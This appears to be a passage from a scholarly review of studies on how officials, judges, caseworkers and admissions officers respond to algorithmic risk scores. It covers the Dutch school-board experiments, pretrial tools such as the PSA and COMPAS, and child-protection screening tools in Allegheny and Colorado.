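The best-known experiments on public officials found little deference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine that they sat on a school board. Ordinary citizens were suitable participants because lay people sit on Dutch school boards. The board could keep only two of three teachers who were finishing a trial year. For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that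 predicted future performance, supposedly with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, always had a good or mixed written evaluation, while one of her colleagues had a poor one. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had.

The first study, in February 2020, had 605 participants. When the scores came from an algorithm, 11.5% chose to let the lowest-scoring teacher go, compared with 11.9% when the scores came from consultants. More than three-quarters of each group instead chose the teacher with the poor written evaluation. In the second study, with 904 new participants, the figures were 10.8% for the algorithm and 9.5% for the consultants, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

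The third study repeated the task with 1,345 Dutch civil servants in February 2021. They followed the algorithm's advice significantly less often than the consultants' advice, by 4.8% to 8.6%. The earlier studies had found no evidence of automation bias. Summaries of the paper sometimes get the third study's result wrong, probably because the abstract says that it supports the earlier findings "as to automation bias".

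The civil servants answered a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority used a discriminatory algorithm to select families for checks on childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this explains the civil servants' caution. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller, at 6.9% to 8.8%, and no longer significant.

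In the Dutch studies, automation bias means trusting an algorithm more than a human expert who gives the same advice. These studies can't show whether people with an aid make errors that people without one avoid, which was Skitka's question, because every participant saw a score. About one citizen in nine followed the score over the written evaluation, but in the first study's algorithm group about as many picked the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Following the score also may not have been a mistake, since someone who believed the claim that it was 95% accurate could reasonably have preferred it to a personnel officer's opinion.

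Still, obeying 65% of an aid's wrong instructions is very different from setting a score aside nine times out of ten. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that pilots and doctors are used to reliable machines, while their own participants had little experience of algorithms, and they expect deference to grow if officials work with systems that perform well. This can't be the whole explanation, since Skitka's participants were students, not pilots. The layout of the task probably matters too. The Dutch participants had a single decision to make, and the evidence against the score was in the same small table as the score itself. Skitka's students had to look away from a moving target to find the evidence against the aid. A caseworker with forty files and a score at the top of each is in a situation closer to that of the students.

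### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe, for example about an ethnic group. This is called selective adherence, and averages can hide it. In their second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the lowest-scoring teacher a typical Dutch surname for some participants and the name El Amrani, common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, for others. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% let the teacher go when she had the Dutch name and 12.3% when she was called El Amrani. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow scores selectively, whether the scores come from machines or from humans.

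The detailed figures, which give the share of participants who let the lowest-scoring teacher go, make that conclusion less secure for machines.

| Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan-Dutch surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Among citizens, nearly all of the difference comes from those who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the gap was one percentage point. The study was too small to establish whether the two gaps differ, so it doesn't show that algorithms are safer in this respect, but it offers little direct evidence of selective adherence to algorithms. The combined result is statistically significant by the usual standard only if the test looks for a difference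 in the predicted direction alone (p = 0.042); the two-sided p-value is 0.083.

By contrast, the civil servants were less likely to let the teacher go if she had a Moroccan-Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that the civil servants, who belonged to a survey panel linked to the government, may have wanted to give answers that looked fair. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and we couldn't predict from either how the same people would handle a real case a few years later.

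Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe another experiment that supports the idea of selective adherence more directly. Green and Chen (2019) asked lay people to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The participants followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. But in a similar experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), people did not significantly change their predictions in response to an algorithm, even when they were told it was accurate or had an incentive to be right.

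In a hiring experiment, participants adopted the bias in an AI's advice. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, summarises the experiment, in which people chose between job candidates with the help of an AI that favoured some racial groups. They selected the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. The 90% figure is a maximum, not an average. The candidates may well have been closely matched, since people working alone showed no preference between the groups, and in that case even weak advice could have decided the choice.

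That makes the result more relevant to hiring, where many applicants for a job look alike on paper. In the Dutch task, the written evaluations gave participants a strong reason to reject the score. A recruiter with 200 similar applications may have no such reason for any of them. Over a year, a preference could exclude a whole group even though each choice would look defensible to the recruiter and to anyone who later checked it.

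### From the laboratory to the office

Experimenters can say that a participant followed wrong advice because they know the right answer, such as whether the gauge was in the red zone or the woman had cancer. For most risk scores, nobody can say that the advice was wrong in a single case, because a probability describes a group. An official can notice that a score rests on someone else's criminal record or omits a fact in the file, but she can't see from her screen that the model underestimates the risk for a certain kind of family. The experiments therefore probably make checking look easier than it is for the officials whom laws and contracts rely on to do it.

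The advice in these experiments also tends to be wrong more often than it would be in practice. The flight aid was wrong on 12% of events, the invented mammography system on 30% of its test images and the commercial one on nearly half of a specially chosen set. Frequent errors may make participants more careful, while an official whose system has been right for months may stop checking. But rare errors do less damage in total. Suppose that a score is badly wrong in 20 of 1,000 files, and that this reduces the share of those 20 that staff get right from 71% to 39%, as it did for the Nottingham readers. Six or seven more people then receive a wrong decision. The effect on each of them may be severe, but an agency that looked only at its overall results would have trouble noticing the extra errors.

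Nobody lost a job or went without treatment because of an answer in the flight, mammography or school-board experiments. Real consequences might make people more careful, or more eager to avoid the extra penalty that McLaughlin and Spiess attach to a failed override. Most laboratory tasks leave that penalty out, because a participant who rejects a score doesn't have to convince a manager or worry about press coverage.

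The results about instructions may be the most useful for the question of responsibility. Students who saw "Verify" on the screen at every prompt, and students who were ordered to check, did not do detectably better than the others. An organisation that labels a score "advisory only" and tells staff to use their own judgment is doing much the same thing, so it would need its own evidence that its staff respond better than the students did. It also controls things that probably matter more, such as how many files each person handles, where the cut-off lies, and whether the evidence against a score appears beside it or on another screen.

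## Bail and sentencing scores put before judges

Kentucky has used risk scores before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works. Unlike laboratory tasks, court records from places like Kentucky can show how experienced officials respond to advice when a real person may go to jail.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment, which Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey use statewide, gives a judge two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new offence. It also gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent offence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the developers apparently estimated the weight of each fact it uses with a standard statistical method, then rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The assessment does not use race or gender.

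A second formula turns the three results into advice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, this formula also uses other information, such as the type of charge, and has four possible recommendations. The mildest is a signature bond, where the defendant signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing. The other three are cash bonds on increasingly strict terms. A defendant with a cash bond has to deposit the money before the jail will release her, so some defendants stay in jail.

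The scores estimate risk, but the second formula, written by county officials, also reflects how much risk the county will accept and what resources it has. A defendant who scores 4 on both scales could work out why from her record and the published weights, but she would have to ask those officials why a 4 means cash bail.

### The Dane County trial

Imai and colleagues tested the PSA in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. They randomised by case rather than by judge, so that in half the cases the judge received a printout of the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history, on which both were based. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family or ties to the area.

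The published analyses cover 1,891 people arrested in the first 12 months, whom the researchers followed for another year. These figures are interim, and the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), supersedes them wherever the two differ.

Imai and colleagues conclude that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. In the interim data, 705 of the 943 defendants without the PSA got a signature bond, as did 705 of the 948 with it. About 29% of defendants without the PSA and 30% of those with it later missed court, and 28% and 27%, respectively, committed a new offence.

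The results change when we separate the defendants by the PSA's recommendation. The researchers calculated it for every case, including those where the judge never saw it. The counts come from Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis of the same trial.

| PSA recommendation | Got cash bail, judge without the PSA | Got cash bail, judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
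| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

When the judge saw the PSA printout, defendants with a recommendation of cash bail were more likely to get it, and the others were less likely to. Among 1,000 defendants, about 30 more of those with a cash recommendation got cash bail and about 22 fewer of the rest did, so the total number given cash bail barely changed. The PSA still changed the result for roughly one defendant in 20, or more if it also moved some decisions away from the recommendation. The resulting rise in agreement between decisions and recommendations is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

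Of the 173 people who got cash bail after the judge saw a recommendation to impose it, about 28 would probably have got a signature bond if the judge hadn't seen it. Anyone among the 173 who wants to complain can't show that they are one of the 28, and neither the county nor the judge could identify those people.

The PSA may also have affected women and men differently. With the PSA, 16.2% of women got cash bail, compared with 20.9% without it. For men, the figures were 28.2% and 26.4%. Only 400 women took part, so the difference for women could easily be due to chance, and Imai and colleagues call the evidence merely suggestive. Their more detailed analysis suggests that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk, in which case it wasn't helping the judge tell dangerous women from safe ones. They found no clear effect on differences between white and non-white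 men.

### Whether the judge's decisions improved

Counting the judge's mistakes is hard because a defendant in jail has little chance to miss court. The trial gets round this by assigning defendants to two groups at random, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would miss court if given a signature bond. If fewer people with signature bonds miss court in one group, the judge must have set cash bail for more of the people in that group who would have missed court.

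Defendants who got a signature bond and then missed court made up 23.1% of all defendants when the judge did not see the PSA and 23.3% when the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new offences or violent offences. The best rule they found for when to show the judge the PSA was to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores on both scales and the flag for violence. That rule would have reduced the error rate for new offences by only about one percentage point.

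They then estimated that if the court had always followed the PSA, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. For missed court dates, the judge working alone did better than the PSA as long as a needless cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent offences, the judge did better even if a needless cash bail is considered only about a third as bad as the offence. These results partly reflect the county's formula for turning scores into recommendations, rather than the scores themselves. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge working alone imposed it in 25%. With a higher cut-off, the same scores would have led to fewer needless cash bails.

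Judges often agree with a tool they haven't seen because both rely on similar facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied about 22,000 bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The researchers tried to predict each magistrate's decisions by asking at most five yes-or-no questions about each case. After they set aside the cases that no simple rule explained, the questions predicted at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The most useful facts were the defendant's age, earlier warrants and type of charge.

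The 85% is only slightly better than always predicting refusal, since the magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases. But the study does show that the result depends heavily on which magistrate decides. A single magistrate reached the same result in similar cases 76% of the time, while different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Compared with that difference, a score that changes one result in 20 has little influence on the court as a whole.

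Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have at most modest effects, but they rely heavily on the Dane County trial, and one county is a narrow basis. They also give the judge's agreement rate with the PSA as 70%, which is the rate in cases where the judge was not given the PSA.

### Kentucky's recommendation in practice

In the months after Kentucky's 2011 law required judges to consider the score, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that release rose after the law but then fell back as judges returned to their old habits.

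A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a lawyers' organisation, concludes that this reform and a similar one in Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. This is compatible with Albright's finding that the recommendation made judges more lenient, because bail decisions can become more lenient without changing the number of people in jail. For example, a defendant who would have paid $500 and gone home now goes home without paying, a saving that matters to someone with little money.

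According to the brief, judges also varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release, according to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Albright had examined the causes in an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). She found that judges in whiter counties responded more strongly to the law, and that judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for a black defendant at moderate risk than for a similar white defendant. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article from the Kentucky Law Journal, uses her paper, among others, to argue for changes to the tool.

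A recommendation can therefore widen a gap between two groups even if it is the same for both and both benefit. Suppose 100 white and 100 black defendants all have the same score, and judges release 30 from each group without money bail. A new law then recommends releasing all 200 this way. If judges accept the advice more readily for white defendants, they might release 60 white defendants and 45 black defendants. An audit of the score would find nothing wrong, because the gap comes from the judges' overrides. Albright found this pattern, called selective adherence, in a real court, but could compare defendants only on the facts in the records, and judges may have seen other differences.

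Studies that compare a court before and after a reform can also make a score seem responsible for effects that other changes caused. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, by the research organisation MDRC, examined a set of changes that raised the share of defendants released before trial. Most of the changes in release conditions happened before staff had completed the PSA report, so the information in it could have had only a small effect on conditions. MDRC found no evidence that the reform made people miss court or face new charges more often.

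Summaries of the research have the same problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review of 22 observational studies, which found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. That would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%, though they call the reduction small. The better reason for caution is that the review rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias.

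### Longer and shorter sentences in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The score came with a recommendation to give them a punishment other than jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports that the reform lengthened sentences for people with high scores and shortened them for people with low scores. As a result, the average sentence hardly changed and incarceration did not fall detectably.

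Many judges departed from the tool's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the tool advised. Race also predicted departures, but black defendants tended to get longer sentences than advised, which suggests bias.

Leniency towards young defendants is harder to call a mistake. Young people reoffend more often, so a score that only predicts reoffending will tend to rate them as high risk. A judge who agrees with the prediction may still be lenient, believing that a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a man of 40 who did the same thing. Sentencing law allows judges to consider what someone deserves as well as what he might do next.

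Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the diversion advice. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They estimated this increase by assuming that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned people who seemed more dangerous for reasons the score leaves out, the true increase would be larger.

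Judges in Virginia used the tool less over time. We would expect the opposite if officials gradually stopped checking the advice, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the decline should calm fears of automation bias in the courts. But the evidence comes from one state with an older tool, and Virginia's judges had other aims that gave them reasons to ignore it. Judges might resist a tool less if it seemed to serve their aims.

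### Defendants on either side of a label

Most of these studies can't separate the effect of a label from the effect of the facts behind it. A judge may treat a "high risk" defendant harshly because of the label or because the defendant has six convictions. Cowgill (2018), a working paper on COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case, separated the two using bail decisions in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS converts a numerical score into a label of low, medium or high risk. Defendants just above a cut-off have nearly the same records as those just below it, so if judges treat the two groups very differently, the label is the likely cause.

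Cowgill found that defendants just above a COMPAS cut-off spent longer in jail before trial than those just below, and that the risk labels had a larger effect on black defendants. The choice of cut-off was therefore one cause of the longer detention, and whoever chose it can't put all the responsibility on the judge. We can't tell from this method whether COMPAS increased detention overall, because it covers only people near a cut-off, and labelling that harms those just above the line may help those just below it.

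### When overrides improve on the algorithm

An override can correct a mistake or introduce one, depending on the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who often overrode a tool that recommended release or detention. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most would have done about as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

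Like the Dane County researchers, they could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they relied on the random assignment of cases to judges. If two judges receive similar defendants and one releases more of them, the outcomes of those additional people give some evidence of how defendants the stricter judge would have jailed behave when released. The method works only if enough judges are lenient, and it provides the least information about defendants whom no judge releases.

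The other judges improved on the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's description of the 2025 version of the study, the researchers collected extra details from the case reports to see what these judges did differently. The better judges were much less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges tended to detain people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or reoffend. The sample contained only 62 judges. If they split as they did in the 2022 draft, about six beat the algorithm, which is too few for firm conclusions about what makes a good judge.

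Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared decisions by judges in New York with the predictions of a machine-learning model. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or incarceration by up to 41.9%.

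The algorithm beats most judges in these two studies, while the judge beats the PSA in Dane County, but the tools and tests differ. The researchers built the New York model themselves; it was more complex than the PSA, and its gains exist only in simulation. The Dane County test compared the judge with a whole policy, including a cut-off that local officials had set low. We can't infer from either result that judges in general should defer to scores or ignore them.

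To improve overrides, a court could record the reason for each one and later check which kinds of reason had been good. Reasons such as "flight risk", which Kentucky's judges gave, are too vague for this because they only repeat what the score was supposed to estimate.

### A score, a recommendation and a default

The studies disagree partly because some tested bare scores, while others tested recommendations or defaults. A judge who already knows the defendant's record may learn little from a bare score. A recommendation adds someone else's opinion about what to do, and gives the judge someone to share the blame with. A default goes further, because it takes effect unless an official acts to prevent it.

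Dane County's printout contained both the scores and a recommendation, so the trial can't show which influenced the judge. Kentucky's law came close to making no money bail the default for defendants below the cut-off, since a judge who wanted money bail had to justify it, but a judge still had to decide each case. If a court released every low-risk defendant automatically unless a judge objected within a day, its records would show almost perfect agreement between judges and the scores, but no judge would have formed an opinion about most of those defendants. An agency could hardly defend such a system by saying that a person had made each decision.

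Outside pressure can also change how much weight judges give the same recommendation. In their study of elections, Angelova and colleagues found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain more closely just before the vote, with little change in the rate at which defendants missed court or reoffended. This may have protected the judges, but it doesn't seem to have made the public noticeably safer. Voters can remove a judge who releases the wrong person, but they can't remove the people who set the tool's cut-off unless, as in Kentucky, those people are elected legislators who voted for it in public.

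## Scores shown to child-protection workers and college admissions readers

A judge who sets bail usually has the defendant in court, but a child-protection worker deciding whether to investigate a family has often only heard about it from someone else, such as a teacher, and may have just a few minutes to choose. A report is "screened in" if she sends an investigator and "screened out" if she doesn't. Families often never learn of reports that are screened out, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a trial of a risk score in Colorado.

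### What the Allegheny score predicts

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), staff question the caller, look up the family in the county's records and consider the score before they screen the report in or out.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool worked in 2016 and 2017. One statistical model estimated the probability that the county would remove a child from home, and a second estimated the probability that someone would report the child again. Both used records of earlier reports, welfare benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health for everyone linked to the report. The tool converted each probability into a rank from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest rank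 any child in the report received from either model. A score of 19 could therefore mean that one sibling was likely to be removed, or only that another report was likely.

Only the removal model's score could trigger a required step. If any child ranked 18 or higher on it, the software displayed "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out. A child who ranked 17 for removal and 20 for being reported again would produce a displayed score of 20 without triggering the rule.

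Neither model estimates whether anyone is abusing the child. The agency itself removes children, so the score partly predicts the county's own behaviour. If staff used to remove children from some kinds of family too readily, the model will rate those families as high risk. Grimon and Mills, whose Colorado tool also predicts removal, defend the choice by arguing that removal is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's data. They also found that children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of kinds linked to maltreatment.

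The ranks are also easy to misread. In the Colorado trial, a score of 1 meant a less than 0.5% chance of removal from home within two years, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. About six out of seven children with a score of 15 would therefore stay at home for those two years, even though 15 is three-quarters of the way to the top score. The screen also displayed the probability, but workers seem to have discussed only the rank.

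### When a fault produced wrong scores

After the Allegheny tool went into use, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low, though most were close to the correct figure. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did, leaving out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

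Workers screened in 66% of all reports that the screen flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. There was no such clear difference for scores that were too high, except in the top band.

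These workers did much better than Skitka's students or the Nottingham mammogram readers, but they may not have noticed that any score was wrong. Workers who never looked at the score would have produced a similar pattern, because they had heard the call and could find the correct information in the family's records. Some workers evidently did respond to the tool. The share of reports screened in, among those that met or would have met the mandatory rule, rose from 58% before the county introduced the tool to 71% afterwards, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain part of that rise.

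The correct score is also only the model's output from accurate data, so a worker who departs from it isn't necessarily wrong. Later decisions by investigators suggest that the workers had good reasons. Among the reports that workers screened in with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, and for 15% of the others.

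Still, the county investigated most of the families the screen had wrongly flagged. It would have investigated some of them without the flag, but nobody knows how many. A worker could correct for the fault in a single case, but she couldn't repair the queries, and a family couldn't learn that its score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise the county for disclosing the fault, which they say few organisations do. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. The researchers think reasons might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

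### A trial that measured harm to children

Grimon and Mills tested a later tool of the same kind in a trial covering 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. After someone read the allegation aloud, the team could look up a score, but only for households randomly assigned to have one. Teams were free to ignore the tool, but they recorded a score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

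Access to the score didn't lead teams to screen in more reports, even for children with high scores. They investigated about 30% of reports, and that share was nearly the same at every score, with or without the tool. Anyone who judged the tool by its agreement rate would conclude that it had no influence.

But teams with the score seem to have chosen different children. Investigators found an injury on about 11% of the children screened in by teams with the score, compared with 6% of those screened in by teams without it. Among children who scored 20 but were screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams didn't have the score and 0.1 above when they did, though this difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

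Grimon and Mills measured harm with an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can point to abuse or neglect, including visits for injuries and drug exposure. Access to the score reduced this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), with a 95% interval from almost no change to a fall of 0.10. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, but the interval runs from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%.

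This evidence is encouraging but fragile. The researchers had specified the six measures in advance, but not the index that combines them. All six measures fell, but none of the falls was statistically significant at the 5% level. The trial is also part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose team developed the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Earlier drafts of the paper reported a highly significant reduction in differences in harm between groups of children, but Grimon and Mills now attribute that result to a software error. The estimated differences still shrink by half or more, but the result is no longer statistically significant. Teams without the tool investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. This gap largely disappeared among teams with the tool, though only 170 Black children took part. Rittenhouse,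 Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) study the same question in Allegheny in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Grimon and Mills report that a 2024 version of that research found smaller racial disparities in the agency's interventions after it began using the tool.

The Colorado score may have helped teams without being followed, by saving them from piecing together old records and leaving more time to compare the new allegation with the family's past. The model used the family's history but not the new allegation. Teams with the score wrote slightly more often about who had custody, about other children in the home, and about what was new or had happened before. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number, high or low, would have prompted teams to make that comparison.

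They also simulated a rule that would require an investigation above a certain score, as Allegheny's rule nearly does. The simulated rule added little benefit, because teams with the tool were already finding many of the high-scoring children who would later come to harm.

### What caseworkers said about the scores

Notes and statistics show only indirectly how workers use a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcribed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports soon after the county adopted a similar tool. A trial randomly determined which teams could see the score, so only some of the discussions include one.

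Everyone had received three hours of training. The training explained what kind of records the score used, that the score was not based on the current report, and that no score required a particular action. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a report. They reviewed the family's history and the allegation, reached a first view together, and only then looked at the score.

If the score matched the team's decision, workers said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. Workers had little use for scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described middling scores as useless. The team had to decide whether to investigate, and a score of 8 or 12 didn't favor either choice. The screen also displayed the probability of removal, which a team could have used to set its own cut-off, but nobody discussed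 it.

Very high and very low scores got more attention, especially when they conflicted with the team's judgment. Workers then usually looked for a fault in the score, arguing that it gave too much weight to old events, exaggerated certain risks such as a parent's drinking, or couldn't take account of the family's present situation. One team screened out a child with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the concerns in the records. In another meeting, a worker guessed that the score would be 8, heard that it was 15, and said she would stick with 8.

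Some of these objections were sound, since the model didn't use the new allegation. Others were guesses. One worker said a score was low because the only history was a drink-driving charge, but this model didn't use parents' criminal records. Several workers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials or didn't know what the scores meant, so although they were free to reject a score, they could not have explained it to a parent.

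In the transcripts, a high score changed the decision only twice. One team had planned to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. Another had planned to take no new action on an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the workers contacted the colleagues on that case and proposed a joint investigation. A third team decided to screen out a report but worried that a supervisor might overturn the decision "because of the score". McLaughlin and Spiess include this kind of pressure in their model, although it seems to have been rare here.

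The workers followed the procedure and looked up the scores. They did not oppose the tool on principle or treat the scores as a threat to their profession. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the county's established procedure, which relied on consensus, may have made workers less likely to defer to the score.

They also found no significant association between scores and decisions (β = −0.02, p = 0.72). But there were so few cases that the odds of an investigation could still be roughly 80% higher or 60% lower for a family whose score is ten points higher. Even if there were no association, the scores could still influence decisions, as the trial by Grimon and Mills suggests. The transcripts are better evidence because they record what workers said before and after they saw the score. However, they come from one county in the tool's early days, and the workers knew that researchers were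 recording them.

### Two possible scores for each college applicant

To separate the effect of a score's value from the effect of its presence, researchers have to show everyone a score and change only the number, but giving some people a worse score on purpose would be unethical. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using two models that were about equally accurate but often gave different scores.

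The experiment took place at a highly selective American university in its 2021–22 admissions cycle, with 19,545 applications. Beside each application, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 that estimated the applicant's chance of admission, based on the university's past decisions. Officers could use it to decide which applications to read first or to notice applicants they might otherwise overlook, but no score led to automatic admission or rejection. The two models used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one learned from a single year of applications and the other from two.

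The two models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and the average gap across all applicants was 1.5 points. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the officers, who didn't know which model it came from. When the scores differed, chance therefore determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower one.

| Applicants with two different scores | Admitted, lower score shown | Admitted, higher score shown | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
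|---|---|---|---|
| First model's score higher (7,166) | 4.20% | 4.48% | +0.29 (−0.65 to +1.23) |
| Second model's score higher (7,139) | 3.71% | 4.27% | +0.56 (−0.34 to +1.46) |
| All (14,305) | 3.96% | 4.38% | +0.42 (−0.23 to +1.07) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The effects also didn't consistently grow with the gap between the two scores, although we would expect them to if officers relied heavily on the score. Lee and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, decisions depended little on which model's score the officers saw.

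The interval is wide relative to the admission rate of about 4%. The experiment can't exclude an increase of 1.07 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's chance to about 5%, or by more than a quarter. The applicants with the best chances offer a more sensitive test, but there were fewer of them. Among those who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, Lee and colleagues report an average effect of −0.5 points. The admission rates in their table imply +0.5 instead, apparently because some signs are reversed. Either way, the effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

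Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to get in. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores mattered to the decisions, but the models had learned to predict the university's choices, so their predictions would match those choices even if no officer had looked at the scores.

Because every application had a score, the experiment can't show what would have happened without one. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers ignored the scores or used them but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same.

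### Whether an ignored score supports the advisory argument

The Douglas County transcripts show that advice does not always steer the person who receives it. The advisory argument's third premise, that the person could have decided otherwise, was true there in practice as well as on paper. Discretion can also benefit the people a tool scores. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Allegheny's hotline, in which Cheng and colleagues found a 9% gap between the rates at which workers screened in Black and white children. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap.

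Scores have had more influence elsewhere. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score with the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and reduced later reports of maltreatment. Little changed for children at lower risk. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) covers 121 counties in eight states and reports that adopting such tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1% on average. The effect could have been large in some agencies and absent in others.

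Differences between these settings may explain some of the variation. In Douglas County, workers formed a view before they saw the score, while Allegheny required a supervisor's approval in cases with the highest scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that Allegheny's workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and wonder whether later recruits would be as good at catching its errors. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than less experienced workers to screen in a report, even after accounting for its score. None of these studies varied training, time or procedure at random, so they can't establish how much each one matters.

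If a score's influence depends on such conditions, a vendor can't use the Douglas County study to defend its product everywhere. Workers there had several colleagues, 12 minutes per report, the full records and no rule tied to the score. A county that gave the same software to one worker with two minutes per report might get very different results. The deployer chooses these conditions, so evidence that its staff are free to reject a score supports its defence only while it maintains them, and it is still responsible for what its staff decide.

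Evidence that workers ignore a score also weakens the vendor's case for selling it, because counties adopt these tools to improve their choice of which families to investigate. If the score changed nothing, the vendor did not contribute to the outcome and doesn't need to argue that the score only advises. But a vendor that cites the 21% fall in injury admissions is claiming that its score changes decisions, and some of those changes will have led to investigations that would not otherwise have happened.

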